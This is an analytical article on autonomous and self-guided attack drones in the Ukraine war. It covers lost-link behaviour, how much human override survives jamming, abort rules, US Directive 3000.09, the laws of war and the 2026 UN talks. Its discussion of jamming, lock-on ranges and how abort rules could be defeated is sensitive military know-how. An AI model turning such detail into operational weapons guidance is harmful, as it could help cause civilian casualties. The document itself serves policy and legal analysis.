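A drone that continues its attack after losing its link to the pilot already does most of what a target-selecting drone must do. It flies without commands, follows an object through the dive and sets off its charge with nobody able to stop it. craigssmith makes a similar point in the newsletter article *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, writing that drones could already navigate alone, continue under jamming and finish a strike, and that the trial Kokhanovskyy describes appears to remove the last human step, choosing the target.

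Jamming also gives armies a reason to remove the need for a pilot to mark the target. Target lock helps only if the pilot still has video when the target comes into view. If a module can lock on from 500 metres but a jammer cuts the link at two kilometres, the pilot cannot mark a target and the drone flies on without one. Software that finds the target itself could rescue some of those attacks. The demand for it comes from losses to jamming, as the demand for terminal guidance did, but these losses happen further from the target.

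Once a drone can find its own target, it no longer needs a radio. Removing the radio saves some weight and money, but it also means that no one can approve or cancel the attack. An army could give up the human veto without ever explicitly deciding to, by no longer fitting radios that enemy jamming had made nearly useless.

Militaries have less reason to let drones choose their own targets when the link to the pilot works. Azov's Hornet crews, who could often watch the road through Starlink, still decided for themselves whether to attack. Russia has less access to Starlink, so it has more to gain from drones that search for targets on their own.

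Drones that send nothing back are also hard to improve. The Bumblebee got better because engineers studied data from its flights and sent out new software. If a drone with no link attacks a shed by mistake, its makers may never find out, and the next version may do the same.

An army also has to keep such drones away from its own soldiers, which may partly explain where they have appeared. Russia sent its Molniyas to a Ukrainian-held city and Ukraine tested its drone in Crimea, so neither had many of its own troops nearby. But the trial near Chasiv Yar took place close to the front, where a small error in the search boundary could have put Ukrainian soldiers inside it.

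## What control does a person keep once the drone is released?

While the radio link works, the pilot of a self-guided drone can usually watch the attack and break it off. Once the link fails, nobody can change or stop the attack, and the only human control left is the pilot's earlier choice of target. With the longest-range modules, the pilot may have made that choice more than a minute before the drone hits. American policy allows a drone to finish an attack on a target that a person selected, but senior officials must approve most weapons that select targets themselves.

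### From the lock to the lost link

The crew has the most control before the drone locks onto a target. The pilot sees live video, the navigator can check it against a map, and other drones may be watching the same place. The crew can compare possible targets, approach from another direction or call off the attack.

Software that highlights possible targets, as the Bumblebee's does, can influence the operator's choice even at this point. Molfar cites a 2025 study in which Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation over one's own judgement. The risk grows when software proposes more targets in less time, and in the extreme case the operator confirms them without assessing them.

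After the drone locks onto a target, the pilot can still watch the video and take back control if the link holds. NORDA's Underdog shows "ENGAGE" in a red banner and places cross-hairs on the target. To stop the attack, the pilot then has to notice a problem, decide to call it off and get the command to the drone in time. If the link has the two-to-three-second delay that CSIS reports, a drone flying at 31 metres a second covers another 60 to 95 metres before it responds. The pilot in NORDA's demonstration turned his drone away just short of a windshield, so his link must have been much faster.

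A working link also gives little control if nobody is watching the drone. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics says that autonomy lets one operator control more drones at once, according to 24 Канал. Another company, Sine Engineering, makes the Pasika system, which lets one pilot launch dozens of drones and hold them in the air near a target. In the training session that Chivers watched, pilots were to take over individual drones and fly the attacks by hand. If one pilot instead locked three drones on to targets within a few seconds, he could properly watch only one of the dives. A study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also cited by Molfar, found that human control depends on the interface, the operator's training and the time available, as well as a button to cancel the attack.

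The command and video links can fail separately, which leaves the pilot with different kinds of control:

| Stage | What the pilot can see | What the pilot can change | Can the pilot stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lock | Live video and other drones' pictures | Target, route and timing | Yes |
| Locked, both links working | Live video | With some systems, the exact point of impact | Yes, if there is time |
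| Locked, video lost | Nothing from the drone itself | Very little | Perhaps, by sending a command blind |
| Locked, commands lost | Live video | Nothing | No |
| Locked, both links lost | Nothing from the drone itself | Nothing | No |

A small jammer on the target often cuts the command link first. The jammer is close to the drone, which receives the commands, but may be ten kilometres from the pilot, who receives the video. The pilot may therefore be able to watch the whole dive but not stop it. A hill is more likely to block both links at once. A Starlink dropout is also more likely to cut both, because the same terminal carries the video and the commands.

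A second drone can let the crew watch the strike after they lose contact with the attacking drone, but it can't give them back control. At Borysivka, another drone streamed live video of the Bumblebee's strike. If Lipa and Bober had seen a farmer walk up to the warehouse after the signal failed, they could not have stopped the attack.

### The override that jamming removes

The pilot in NORDA's demonstration could override the drone at the last moment, but only while the link worked, and the company developed Underdog for attacks in which the pilot expects to lose the link. The demonstration was a fair test of the tracking, but it gives a misleading idea of how much control a pilot has under jamming.

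CSIS makes a similar claim about Ukrainian practice in general. Its 2025 report says that operators can override autonomous functions and that decisions to attack therefore remain human. Operators can't override a drone whose link is jammed, but the decision to attack is still human if the drone attacks only what a pilot marked.

Many humanitarians and technologists want a trained person to approve every target, and ideally to be able to abort each strike and shut the whole system down. One Bumblebee test pilot told Chivers that "we need to leave the final judgment to the human being". The pilot makes that judgment when locking the drone onto a target. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot can't abort the strike or shut the system down.

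How much losing the override matters depends partly on how often pilots break off a dive because of something they see, and there are no good figures for that. If they almost never do, the loss changes few outcomes. But pilots probably have more reason to break off in towns and on civilian roads than in an empty field near the front, so a single average for the whole war wouldn't help much.

### How old is the last look?

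Small multicopters fly at up to 70 miles an hour, or about 31 metres a second. Early Underdog modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres and the 2025 version over 2,000. If the link fails just after the lock, the pilot's last look is as old as the rest of the flight is long:

| Distance at lock | Time to impact | How far a walker gets | How far a car at 50 km/h gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 13 seconds | 18 m | 180 m |
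| 2,000 m | 64 seconds | 90 m | 890 m |

To be sure that nobody on foot will reach the target before the drone does, a pilot must therefore check everything within 18 metres of it in the first case and within 90 metres in the second, an area 25 times as large. The pilot also sees less detail from the greater distance. If a truck 2.5 metres wide is 20 pixels wide in the image from a kilometre away, a person half a metre wide is ten pixels wide from 400 metres and two from 2,000. A camera with a good zoom would show more detail, but many cheap FPV drones don't have one.

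The distances in the table are for people and cars moving near the target. If the target itself drives away at 50 kilometres an hour, the drone gains on it by only about 17 metres per second. A chase that starts from 400 metres takes 23 seconds, during which the car covers 320 metres. From 2,000 metres, the chase takes nearly two minutes and the car travels 1.6 kilometres, so the attack could end on a street the pilot never saw.

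These are close to the worst cases for drones flying at top speed. If the link holds until the drone is 300 metres from the target, which is plausible with a small jammer, the operator last sees the target only about ten seconds before impact. A Hornet in a steep dive covers its last few hundred metres even faster. But if a drone has no radio, its crew can't intervene after launch, which for a V2U may be an hour before the strike.

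### Shells and missiles can't be recalled either

An artillery crew can't stop a shell after firing it, and at long range the shell may be in the air for a minute or more, about as long as a drone flies after locking on from two kilometres. Gunners often can't see the target at all and rely on someone else's report of what is there. A drone pilot who saw the target 13 seconds before impact is better informed than those gunners.

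An artillery shell flies to a fixed place, while a drone locked onto a target follows that object. If a truck drives off after the gun fires, the shell lands where the truck used to be, and the gunners could have checked that spot beforehand. A drone follows the truck, perhaps into a queue of cars at a checkpoint. Gunners can also estimate in advance how shells will scatter around the aim point, whereas a drone whose tracking slips may fly to a different object.

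Fire-and-forget missiles are a closer comparison. The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that Ukraine has used throughout the full-scale war, locks on to a vehicle before launch and then steers itself to the target. The gunner can't call it back. If the only objection to these drones is that nobody can stop them once they are pursuing a marked target, it applies equally to missiles that armies accepted decades ago.

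The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, even some that find their target only after launch. Crews firing those missiles must use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target in its "acquisition basket", the area it can see when it switches on. Jamming can't remove this control, because the crew exercises it before firing. A drone pilot can do something similar by locking on only where there is no other vehicle that the software could confuse with the target.

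Several differences remain between these missiles and self-guided drones:

- A Javelin covers two kilometres in well under half a minute, so less can change around the target.
- A missile that loses its target soon hits the ground. A quadcopter may have minutes of battery left, enough to turn around and attack something else if its software allows it.
- Missiles are expensive, and armies test them for years. A guidance module can cost less than $100, and crews download new software during the war.
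- Armies mostly keep guided anti-tank missiles for vehicles and fortified positions, while drones routinely chase individual soldiers.

The fairest comparison is with the weapon the army would otherwise have used. A drone locked on to one truck probably gives people more control over who gets hurt than shelling a village would. It gives them less control than a fibre-optic drone, whose pilot can still call off the attack. The comparison with an ordinary radio drone depends on the jamming, which might well have made that drone crash before it reached anyone.

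### What else could the drone do?

The most obvious alternative to continuing the mission by default is to abort when the link fails. No attack would then continue after people had lost the power to stop it. But the enemy could defeat any such drone by jamming its link, which is the problem terminal guidance was meant to solve.

By Jajcay's figures, rescuing every sortie lost to radio trouble might have raised his team's success rate from 43 to 68 percent. A drone that aborts when it loses its link would rescue none of those sorties, so the rate would stay at 43 percent. An army might accept this lower rate for attacks in a city, but is unlikely to on a heavily jammed front.

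The other options don't depend on the radio, so a jammer can't trigger them directly:

- **Abort when the track is lost.** The drone gives up if its software can no longer find the marked object. Smoke and trees would then save some targets, but a drone that has lost its target often misses anyway. It would make sense to allow a short delay, since even a one-second gap takes up 31 metres of flight and a branch can easily cause one.
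- **Disarm after a set time.** A 15-second limit is enough to hit a parked truck from 400 metres, but not one driving away at 50 kilometres an hour, which takes 23. A 30-second limit covers both, and the truck can travel no more than about 420 metres before the charge becomes safe. Drivers who learned the limit could try to outrun it.
- **Confine the attack to an area.** The drone breaks off if the chase leaves a zone that the crew drew beforehand. To obey, it has to know where it is without satellites, which a basic FPV drone doesn't. The Bumblebee might manage, because it estimates its own movement from camera images and motion sensors. The military cost is that vehicles near the edge of the zone can escape.
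- **Never re-acquire a new object.** The drone may find the marked truck again but may not switch to another. Software that can't tell two identical trucks apart can't reliably follow this rule, so a strict version has to forbid re-acquisition altogether. It then becomes much the same as aborting when the track is lost, and has the same cost.

An area limit works best where nearly everything inside is a military target. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks and launched them at Russian air bases. After losing their signal, the drones continued along programmed routes and hit their designated targets, according to 24 Канал. Letting drones operate this way on a town's main road would be far more dangerous.

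After an abort, the drone also has to come down somewhere. If it is disarmed, it still falls with its explosives on board, which endangers whoever finds it and may give the enemy a working guidance module to study. Self-destruction in the air avoids both problems, but it is safe only if nobody is underneath.

Against vehicles, the best compromise is probably for the drone to continue if it loses the link, abort if it loses the track, and have a time limit. If aborting on a lost track gave up a fifth of the attacks that guidance would otherwise have rescued for Jajcay's team, the success rate would fall from 68 to 63 percent. Aborting on a lost link would lower it to 43 percent. But none of these rules would stop a drone that is still tracking the right truck when a bus pulls up beside it.

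It is hard to tell which of these rules Ukraine's drones already follow. Chivers explains that the Bumblebee continues after losing its link, but doesn't say what it or Underdog does after losing its target. 24 Канал's account of the Hornet and the TFL-1 module covers only lost links, and TFL-1's cruise mode also deals only with a lost link.

The best combat evidence on abort rules comes from the Russian Lancet that swerved away from an armoured vehicle in January 2024 and hit debris. Either it had no rule for aborting or its software mistook the debris for the vehicle. Makers have a reason to keep such rules secret. If Russia knew that a drone aborted after one second without a clear view, Russian drivers would carry more smoke.

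### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The lost-link rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, would have let the Bumblebee finish its dive at Borysivka. If communications failed or degraded, the rule barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft from selecting and attacking, on its own, targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

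The rule therefore didn't require the weapon to abort. A weapon that fell outside the rule could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding.

The Pentagon dropped that rule when it revised the policy in 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, called the revision the policy's first major update (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). The new text includes no reason for the change, but its definitions have much the same effect. Under them, a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, though software may track those targets and guide the weapon to them. A drone generally needs senior approval if it has even one mode in which it is meant to select targets itself. This includes a drone that follows marked targets while its link works but searches for its own after the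 link fails.

The 2023 glossary also helps to settle how specific the person's choice has to be. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target doesn't count as a group. The two versions therefore treat attacks without a link as follows:

| What the drone is designed to do after losing its link | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
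| Hit the building or truck that the operator marked | Allowed | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Hit any truck in a particular convoy that the operator selected | Allowed | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Search a road for any truck | Outside the lost-link rule, needs senior approval | Autonomous, needs senior approval |

The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is a borderline case under the American definition. If its propane tanks count as a group that the crew selected, the drone might be semi-autonomous even though software picks the particular tank.

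A drone that switches from one truck to another by mistake doesn't become an autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on what its makers intended, but the strike would be an "unintended engagement". The directive requires designers to reduce the risk of such engagements to an acceptable level. It also states that this doesn't mean never attacking, so a drone that continues its attack without a link could still be allowed.

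The Pentagon requires limits on drones that finish their attacks without a pilot. Its 2012 directive said a weapon had to complete its attack within a time that matched the commander's and operator's intentions, and the 2023 version adds a geographic area. If the weapon can't stay within these limits, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. A drone with no link can't ask, so it must stop. The people using the weapon decide the exact time and area.

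A drone that selects its own targets and can be stopped only by radio doesn't seem to qualify as a supervised autonomous weapon under the US Department of Defense's 2023 definition. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text repeats the old list of causes of failure, which includes jamming and degraded communications. The classification matters mainly for defensive weapons, because some supervised weapons that protect bases and vehicles are exempt from senior review.

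The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, which a war like Ukraine's would probably produce. The directive binds only the American military, so when Ukrainian crews fly Hornets made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, Ukraine decides what the drones may do after losing contact.

The American rules may also change soon. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the existing definitions rather than rewriting them. That approach might preserve the distinction between completing an attack and selecting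 a target.

Congress may set stricter rules than the directive. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require covered weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. If these requirements applied to drones with target lock and the controls had to work under jamming, the bill would rule out continuing the mission by default, which the directive permits. If a radio that works in good conditions were enough to comply, the bill would change little for these drones.

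The draft would also require the military to record how weapons select targets and to set up a database of failures and near misses. The data could eventually show how often drones lose their targets and what they do next. But a one-way drone usually destroys its own records when it explodes, and it can't transmit them after the link fails.

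## Can these drones spare civilians, and what does the law require?

A drone that finishes an attack on a marked target can spare civilians if its pilot chose the target well and little changes in the last few seconds. Sparing civilians is harder when the drone picks its own target, because its software may recognize a truck or a person but can't determine whether the attack is legal. The law of war bans neither kind of drone outright. In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks at the United Nations, governments again failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

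### The rules that already apply

Most of the relevant rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Both Russia and Ukraine have joined it. It sets six requirements that matter here:

- Distinction. Forces may attack only military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.
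- Proportionality. They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low.
- Suspension. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
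- Protection of people out of the fight. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering, or one too badly wounded or sick to fight.
- Weapon review. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

These rules bind people and states, not machines, so what matters is how much a person can do to obey them before the drone starts guiding itself.

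### Verifying one truck or a kind of truck

Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four parts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the target is military under the law, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that passed those checks.

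People can do all four for a marked target before the link fails. Lipa and Bober did much of this at Borysivka before they locked the drone on to the warehouse. Their checks still counted after they lost the signal, but they could not repeat them. They could also judge proportionality from what they saw. An FPV drone's small charge endangers fewer bystanders than a large artillery shell.

A crew that sends a drone to search a road for trucks can decide beforehand that army trucks are lawful targets, train the software on pictures of them, and set how confident it must be before it attacks. But the crew can't confirm the identity of a truck that the drone hasn't found yet. Sari points out that someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. The crew also can't weigh the harm to bystanders without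 knowing where the drone will find the truck.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, concludes from this that people can't delegate legal judgements to a machine. In its view, whoever activates a weapon that selects its own targets must therefore be satisfied at that moment that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation.

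Sari thinks this goes too far. If people had to make every legal judgement before launch, no weapon that selects its own targets could ever be lawful, because nobody could confirm the particular target until after launch. The ICRC doesn't claim that, since it wants to ban only unpredictable systems and those that target people. In Sari's reading, a person must answer for the legal assessment but need not carry out every part of it.

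The disagreement has little practical effect at a military airfield, where a crew can know before launch that nearly everything the drone could hit is a lawful target. It matters a great deal on a public road, where a crew could rarely meet the ICRC's standard and, under Sari's, the drone would have to do the remaining checks itself.

Sari describes three ways to manage those checks. The weapon can return control to a person, make the judgement itself, or break off whenever an attack would raise a legal question it can't handle. Jamming rules out returning control. Sari notes wide agreement that current systems can't judge proportionality, which mostly rules out the second option. A jammed drone would therefore have to break off whenever it might harm a civilian or damage civilian property, and in a town that would mean abandoning many attacks.

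### Calling off an attack

While the link works, a pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the marked truck can break off the attack, and must do so if the expected civilian harm has become excessive. Once the link fails, nobody can stop the drone, but that doesn't by itself breach the duty to suspend an attack, just as being unable to recall an artillery shell doesn't.

The rule on precautions still affects which drone a crew should launch. Suppose a crew wants to hit a truck near a busy market and has both a fibre-optic drone and a radio drone that will continue without its pilot if jammed. The fibre-optic pilot could stop the attack at the last second, so the duty to take feasible precautions favours that drone. If the truck were in an empty field, the choice would make little legal difference. The same reasoning applies to software settings such as time limits and other abort rules. If a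 setting would protect bystanders with little military disadvantage, an army would struggle to argue that using it wasn't feasible.

If a drone has no radio and selects its own target, no person learns anything new from it after launch. Its software can respond to new information only if its developers foresaw what to look for. This is fairly easy for the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition described by Sari. It searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Programming a drone to recognise that children have come out of a house is much harder, especially if it has only a cheap drone's camera.

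### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones by gesturing to the camera. A person watching the video can recognize raised hands, a dropped rifle or a scrap of white cloth as a sign of surrender, and can see that a man on the ground isn't getting up.

If a pilot locks a drone on to a soldier and the link then fails, the drone will continue its attack even if the soldier raises his hands. The pilot hasn't broken the law, because the pilot didn't see the surrender and couldn't have responded to it, but the soldier still dies while the law protects him. A shell could also kill a surrendering soldier, but unlike the drone, it can't follow him if he runs.

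Letting software choose targets makes such deaths more likely, because it may not distinguish a wounded soldier from any other, and a wounded soldier may be easier to hit. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not risk serious violations, including against wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers. It also raises the old ban on giving "no quarter", or fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The reported trial near Chasiv Yar, where drones were to kill everything they detected inside a boundary, is hard to reconcile with that ban unless someone had a way to spare people who surrendered.

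Developers could train software to recognize raised hands. They would have more trouble training it to recognize unconscious soldiers, who can look like they are hiding. An army might also hesitate to field such software, because enemy soldiers would quickly learn to raise their hands whenever they heard a drone.

### What a label can't show

The classes in the Ukrainian ZIR kit include infantry and civilian cars. The civilian car class could help protect civilians if the software blocks attacks on anything in it. But the classes describe what an object looks like, while the lawfulness of an attack often depends on how people are using the object. A civilian car may be a lawful target if it is carrying soldiers to the front, and it may be wrong to hit an army truck if it is full of evacuated villagers. The law also protects uniformed medics, who look much like infantry.

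The ICRC's working paper similarly distinguishes tanks, missiles, warships and military radars, which are military objectives by nature, from objects such as a civilian bus, which is a military objective only while it carries troops. The bus regains its protection when it goes back to ordinary use. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, because the weapons are then less likely to hit something whose status has changed since developers trained the software.

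That limit would exclude much of what Ukraine's Hornets attack. The cars, long-haul lorries and fuel tankers that supply an army are often the same models that civilians drive. A crew may know from intelligence which ones are carrying military fuel, but the drone's camera can't show that.

### How a low error rate can still kill many civilians

Nobody seems to have published a measured error rate for this kind of software under field conditions. The Fourth Law's 80 percent figure for recognizing Shaheds comes from the company itself, and the 25 percent error rate that Molfar mentions is a supposition. Even a measured overall rate would be of limited use, because mistaking a tank for a shed has very different consequences from mistaking a family car for an army vehicle.

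The number of civilians in the area matters as much as the quality of the software. In this invented example, the software recognizes 95 percent of military vehicles and mistakes only 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. A drone attacks everything that the software labels military:

| | Road through a town | Track near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles that pass | 20 | 900 |
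| Civilian vehicles that pass | 980 | 100 |
| Military vehicles attacked | 19 | 855 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked | About 20 | 2 |
| Civilian share of attacks | About half | About 0.2% |

The software is equally good in both places, but civilian vehicles are so common on the town road that the small share it mistakes for military ones outnumbers the military vehicles it finds. To bring the civilian share of attacks there down to 1 percent, the software could mistake no more than about one civilian vehicle in 5,000 for a military one.

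Showing that the drone met this standard would be hard too. It would have to classify about 15,000 varied civilian vehicles without a mistake before testers could be 95 percent confident that its true error rate was below one in 5,000. The testers would also need images from the drone's own camera, taken in the weather and light in which crews would fly it.

A pilot who misjudged 2 percent of civilian vehicles and attacked all of those would do as much harm as software with the same error rate. But a pilot may know where a truck came from, what an intelligence officer said about it, and whether its driver has just stopped to buy bread. Pilots also make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of the same software may take a certain bakery van for an army truck.

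A simple tracker that can only follow a marked object avoids this problem because it doesn't sort passing vehicles into classes. It can still harm civilians if the pilot makes a bad choice, a bystander arrives, or the tracker slips onto another object. Nobody has published field rates for these events either.

### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded governments in March that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review new weapons. A useful review of a drone with target lock would measure how often the lock slips to another object and what the drone does when it loses the target. Reviewers of a drone that selects its own targets would need its error rates in each kind of place where crews might use it.

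The duty is hard to meet when developers keep updating the software during a war, as the Bumblebee's did. An update that makes the drone recognize more trucks may also make it mistake more vans for trucks. Lawyers will have to review each update in days if they treat it as a new weapon, but if they treat it as part of the same weapon, crews may end up using software that differs greatly from any version that was reviewed.

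The protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and neither Ukraine nor Russia seems to have published one for these drones. The draft that UN experts were working on in summer 2026 would have gone further on testing. It called for trials in "realistic and variable operational environments", according to the ICRC's working paper.

### Is a drone that looks safer than a shell?

An artillery shell lands where the gunners aimed it, even if civilians are there. A drone with a camera could reach its target area, find only a school bus and call off the attack. Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI for this reason. The AI would sometimes be wrong, but an unguided bomb has no way to detect civilians. Software also doesn't act out of fear or revenge, as soldiers sometimes do.

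The best argument on the other side, made in a position paper by the ICRC (2026), is that the user of an autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. A gunner who shells a crossroads at least knows the location being attacked. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of weapons that target people.

The comparison with a shell has two weaknesses. First, some self-guided attacks would not otherwise have happened, by shell or any other weapon, because guidance has made some jammer-protected targets worth attacking for the first time. Second, a more accurate weapon can still harm more civilians if an army uses it far more often or in more crowded places.

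The other weakness is that the benefit comes from software that can call off a strike, not from software that selects targets. Developers could give a drone with target lock the same recognition program and have it break off if it detects a bus beside the marked truck. A person would still choose the target, and after the link failed the drone would have at least a crude substitute for the pilot's ability to call off the strike. The case for recognition software is strong, but it supports adding this check to drones that complete an attack more than it supports letting drones choose targets.

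The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends limiting the area, duration and scale of target selection by machines, and allowing it only where civilians are not present. It also calls for human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A drone without a working link can't meet this requirement, however small its search area. An army that accepted the ICRC's limits could therefore let drones select targets only where it could keep the link open, which is where it least needs them to do so.

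### Pilots who attack civilians on purpose

Human control doesn't guarantee that drones spare civilians. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder through months of drone attacks on civilians around Kherson. Pilots with a clear picture and a working link had all the control that critics of autonomous weapons ask for, and they used it to chase civilians who were on foot, on bicycles or in cars. The attacks killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more.

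Autonomy can reduce mistakes by a force that is trying to obey the law, but it can't make a force want to obey it. Better software wouldn't have helped people in Kherson if the same army had chosen the targets. It might even have removed a safeguard, since a pilot can refuse an order to attack a cyclist.

Autonomous terminal guidance changes what investigators can prove. To convict someone of attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to show intent, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness. In Kherson, much of the evidence came from the drones' cameras, because the videos showed what the pilots could see and Russian Telegram channels had posted many of them.

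A drone with target lock leaves similar evidence up to the moment the link fails. The crew's recording shows which object the pilot marked and who was standing near it. If the lock then shifts from a truck to a family car, the recording may show that the pilot meant to hit the truck, which would make the strike on the car look like an accident. A prosecutor could still ask whether a commander knew the lock often shifted between vehicles in traffic but still ordered its use on a busy road.

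A drone that selects targets without a link may leave no recording. Its code may still list the types of target it was looking for, as Ukrainian officials say the Zaporizhzhia Molniya's did. Such a list points to the people who trained the software and planned the flight rather than to a pilot. If it included objects found only at civilian sites, it could be strong evidence of a plan to attack those sites. Encrypting the drone's computer would easily hide the list.

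Without published error rates, a crew that deliberately attacked civilians could also blame the software. A court would have to decide whether a strike on a bus was a malfunction without knowing how often the software malfunctions. Good test records would help an honest commander, but they would also incriminate one who ignored them. That gives armies a reason not to measure error rates, because a commander who knows that half of the attacks on a certain road will hit civilians can hardly claim that such a hit was unexpected.

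Critics call this an accountability gap. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that real responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control of the weapon. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. They have a point about states, because Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, whether or not a particular soldier meant harm. That rule can support a claim for compensation, but it doesn't identify anyone to put on trial. The more people share in training, launching and updating a drone, the harder it is to show that any of them had a guilty mind.

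### What Ukraine and Russia say about human control

Ukraine's stated policy is that a person decides on each attack, and most of what its units describe is consistent with that. The tests in Crimea and the trial near Chasiv Yar, if it took place, are harder to reconcile with the policy. Ukraine seems to have no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, so it is hard to tell whether these tests broke the policy or were exceptions to it.

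Russia also endorses human control. At a UN meeting in September 2026, its delegate called such control important for compliance with the law of war but said each state should decide what form it takes, according to an automatic transcript on the page for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could "significantly reduce" the harm of their use.

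Under that position, a crew that programs a Molniya to look for propane tanks and has no further contact with it could count as exercising human control. Ukraine's policy at least sets a standard that Ukraine's own tests could fail to meet.

### How the UN talks ended

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

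An expert group led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch met for 30 days over three years. On 4 September 2026 it agreed on a report that described autonomous weapons and listed possible rules on human judgement, testing and responsibility. The report left open whether those rules should ever be binding. Austria's delegate said the result fell well short of its hopes, after a few delegations introduced major changes at the last minute.

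The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters kept weakening the text to win over Russia and the United States. By about two o'clock on the last night, it was a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

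JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The step is significant because governments had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. But Russia could block even a voluntary text in 2028, and the outcome does not restrict any drone now flying in Ukraine.

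The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but Russia and the United States joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

### Would the UN text cover a drone that finishes a marked attack?

The expert group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon would mostly not cover these drones. It describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, and a drone that can only follow the object its pilot marked doesn't select a target.

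The difficult question was how specific the person's choice must be. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, already said that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person merely sets the parameters of its targets. The final text also refers to a "specific group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record shortly before the GGE adopted the text that this means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. It does not include a class of objects within which the weapon makes its own choice.

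He also said that the test is what a weapon can do, not what its makers built it for. Applied to the drones in this war, his explanation gives roughly these results:

| What the drone can do | Does the UN description cover it? |
|---|---|
| Follow only the object that a pilot marked | No |
| Choose a truck within one convoy that the crew identified | Probably not |
| Search a road for any truck | Yes |
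| Search for trucks, though on this flight the pilot marks one | Probably |

The last row may matter most. If the Azov officer is right that a Hornet could do everything without a person, the drone might count as autonomous even when its operator marks every target. So might recognition software that loses a marked truck behind trees and then looks for another to follow. Unlike the American directive, In den Bosch's explanation doesn't depend on what the makers intended.

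His remarks interpret a non-binding text, and the experts may change the boundary in 2027 and 2028. Turkey stated for the record that it considers the description open to change, and that human control need not mean constant direct control throughout a weapon's use.

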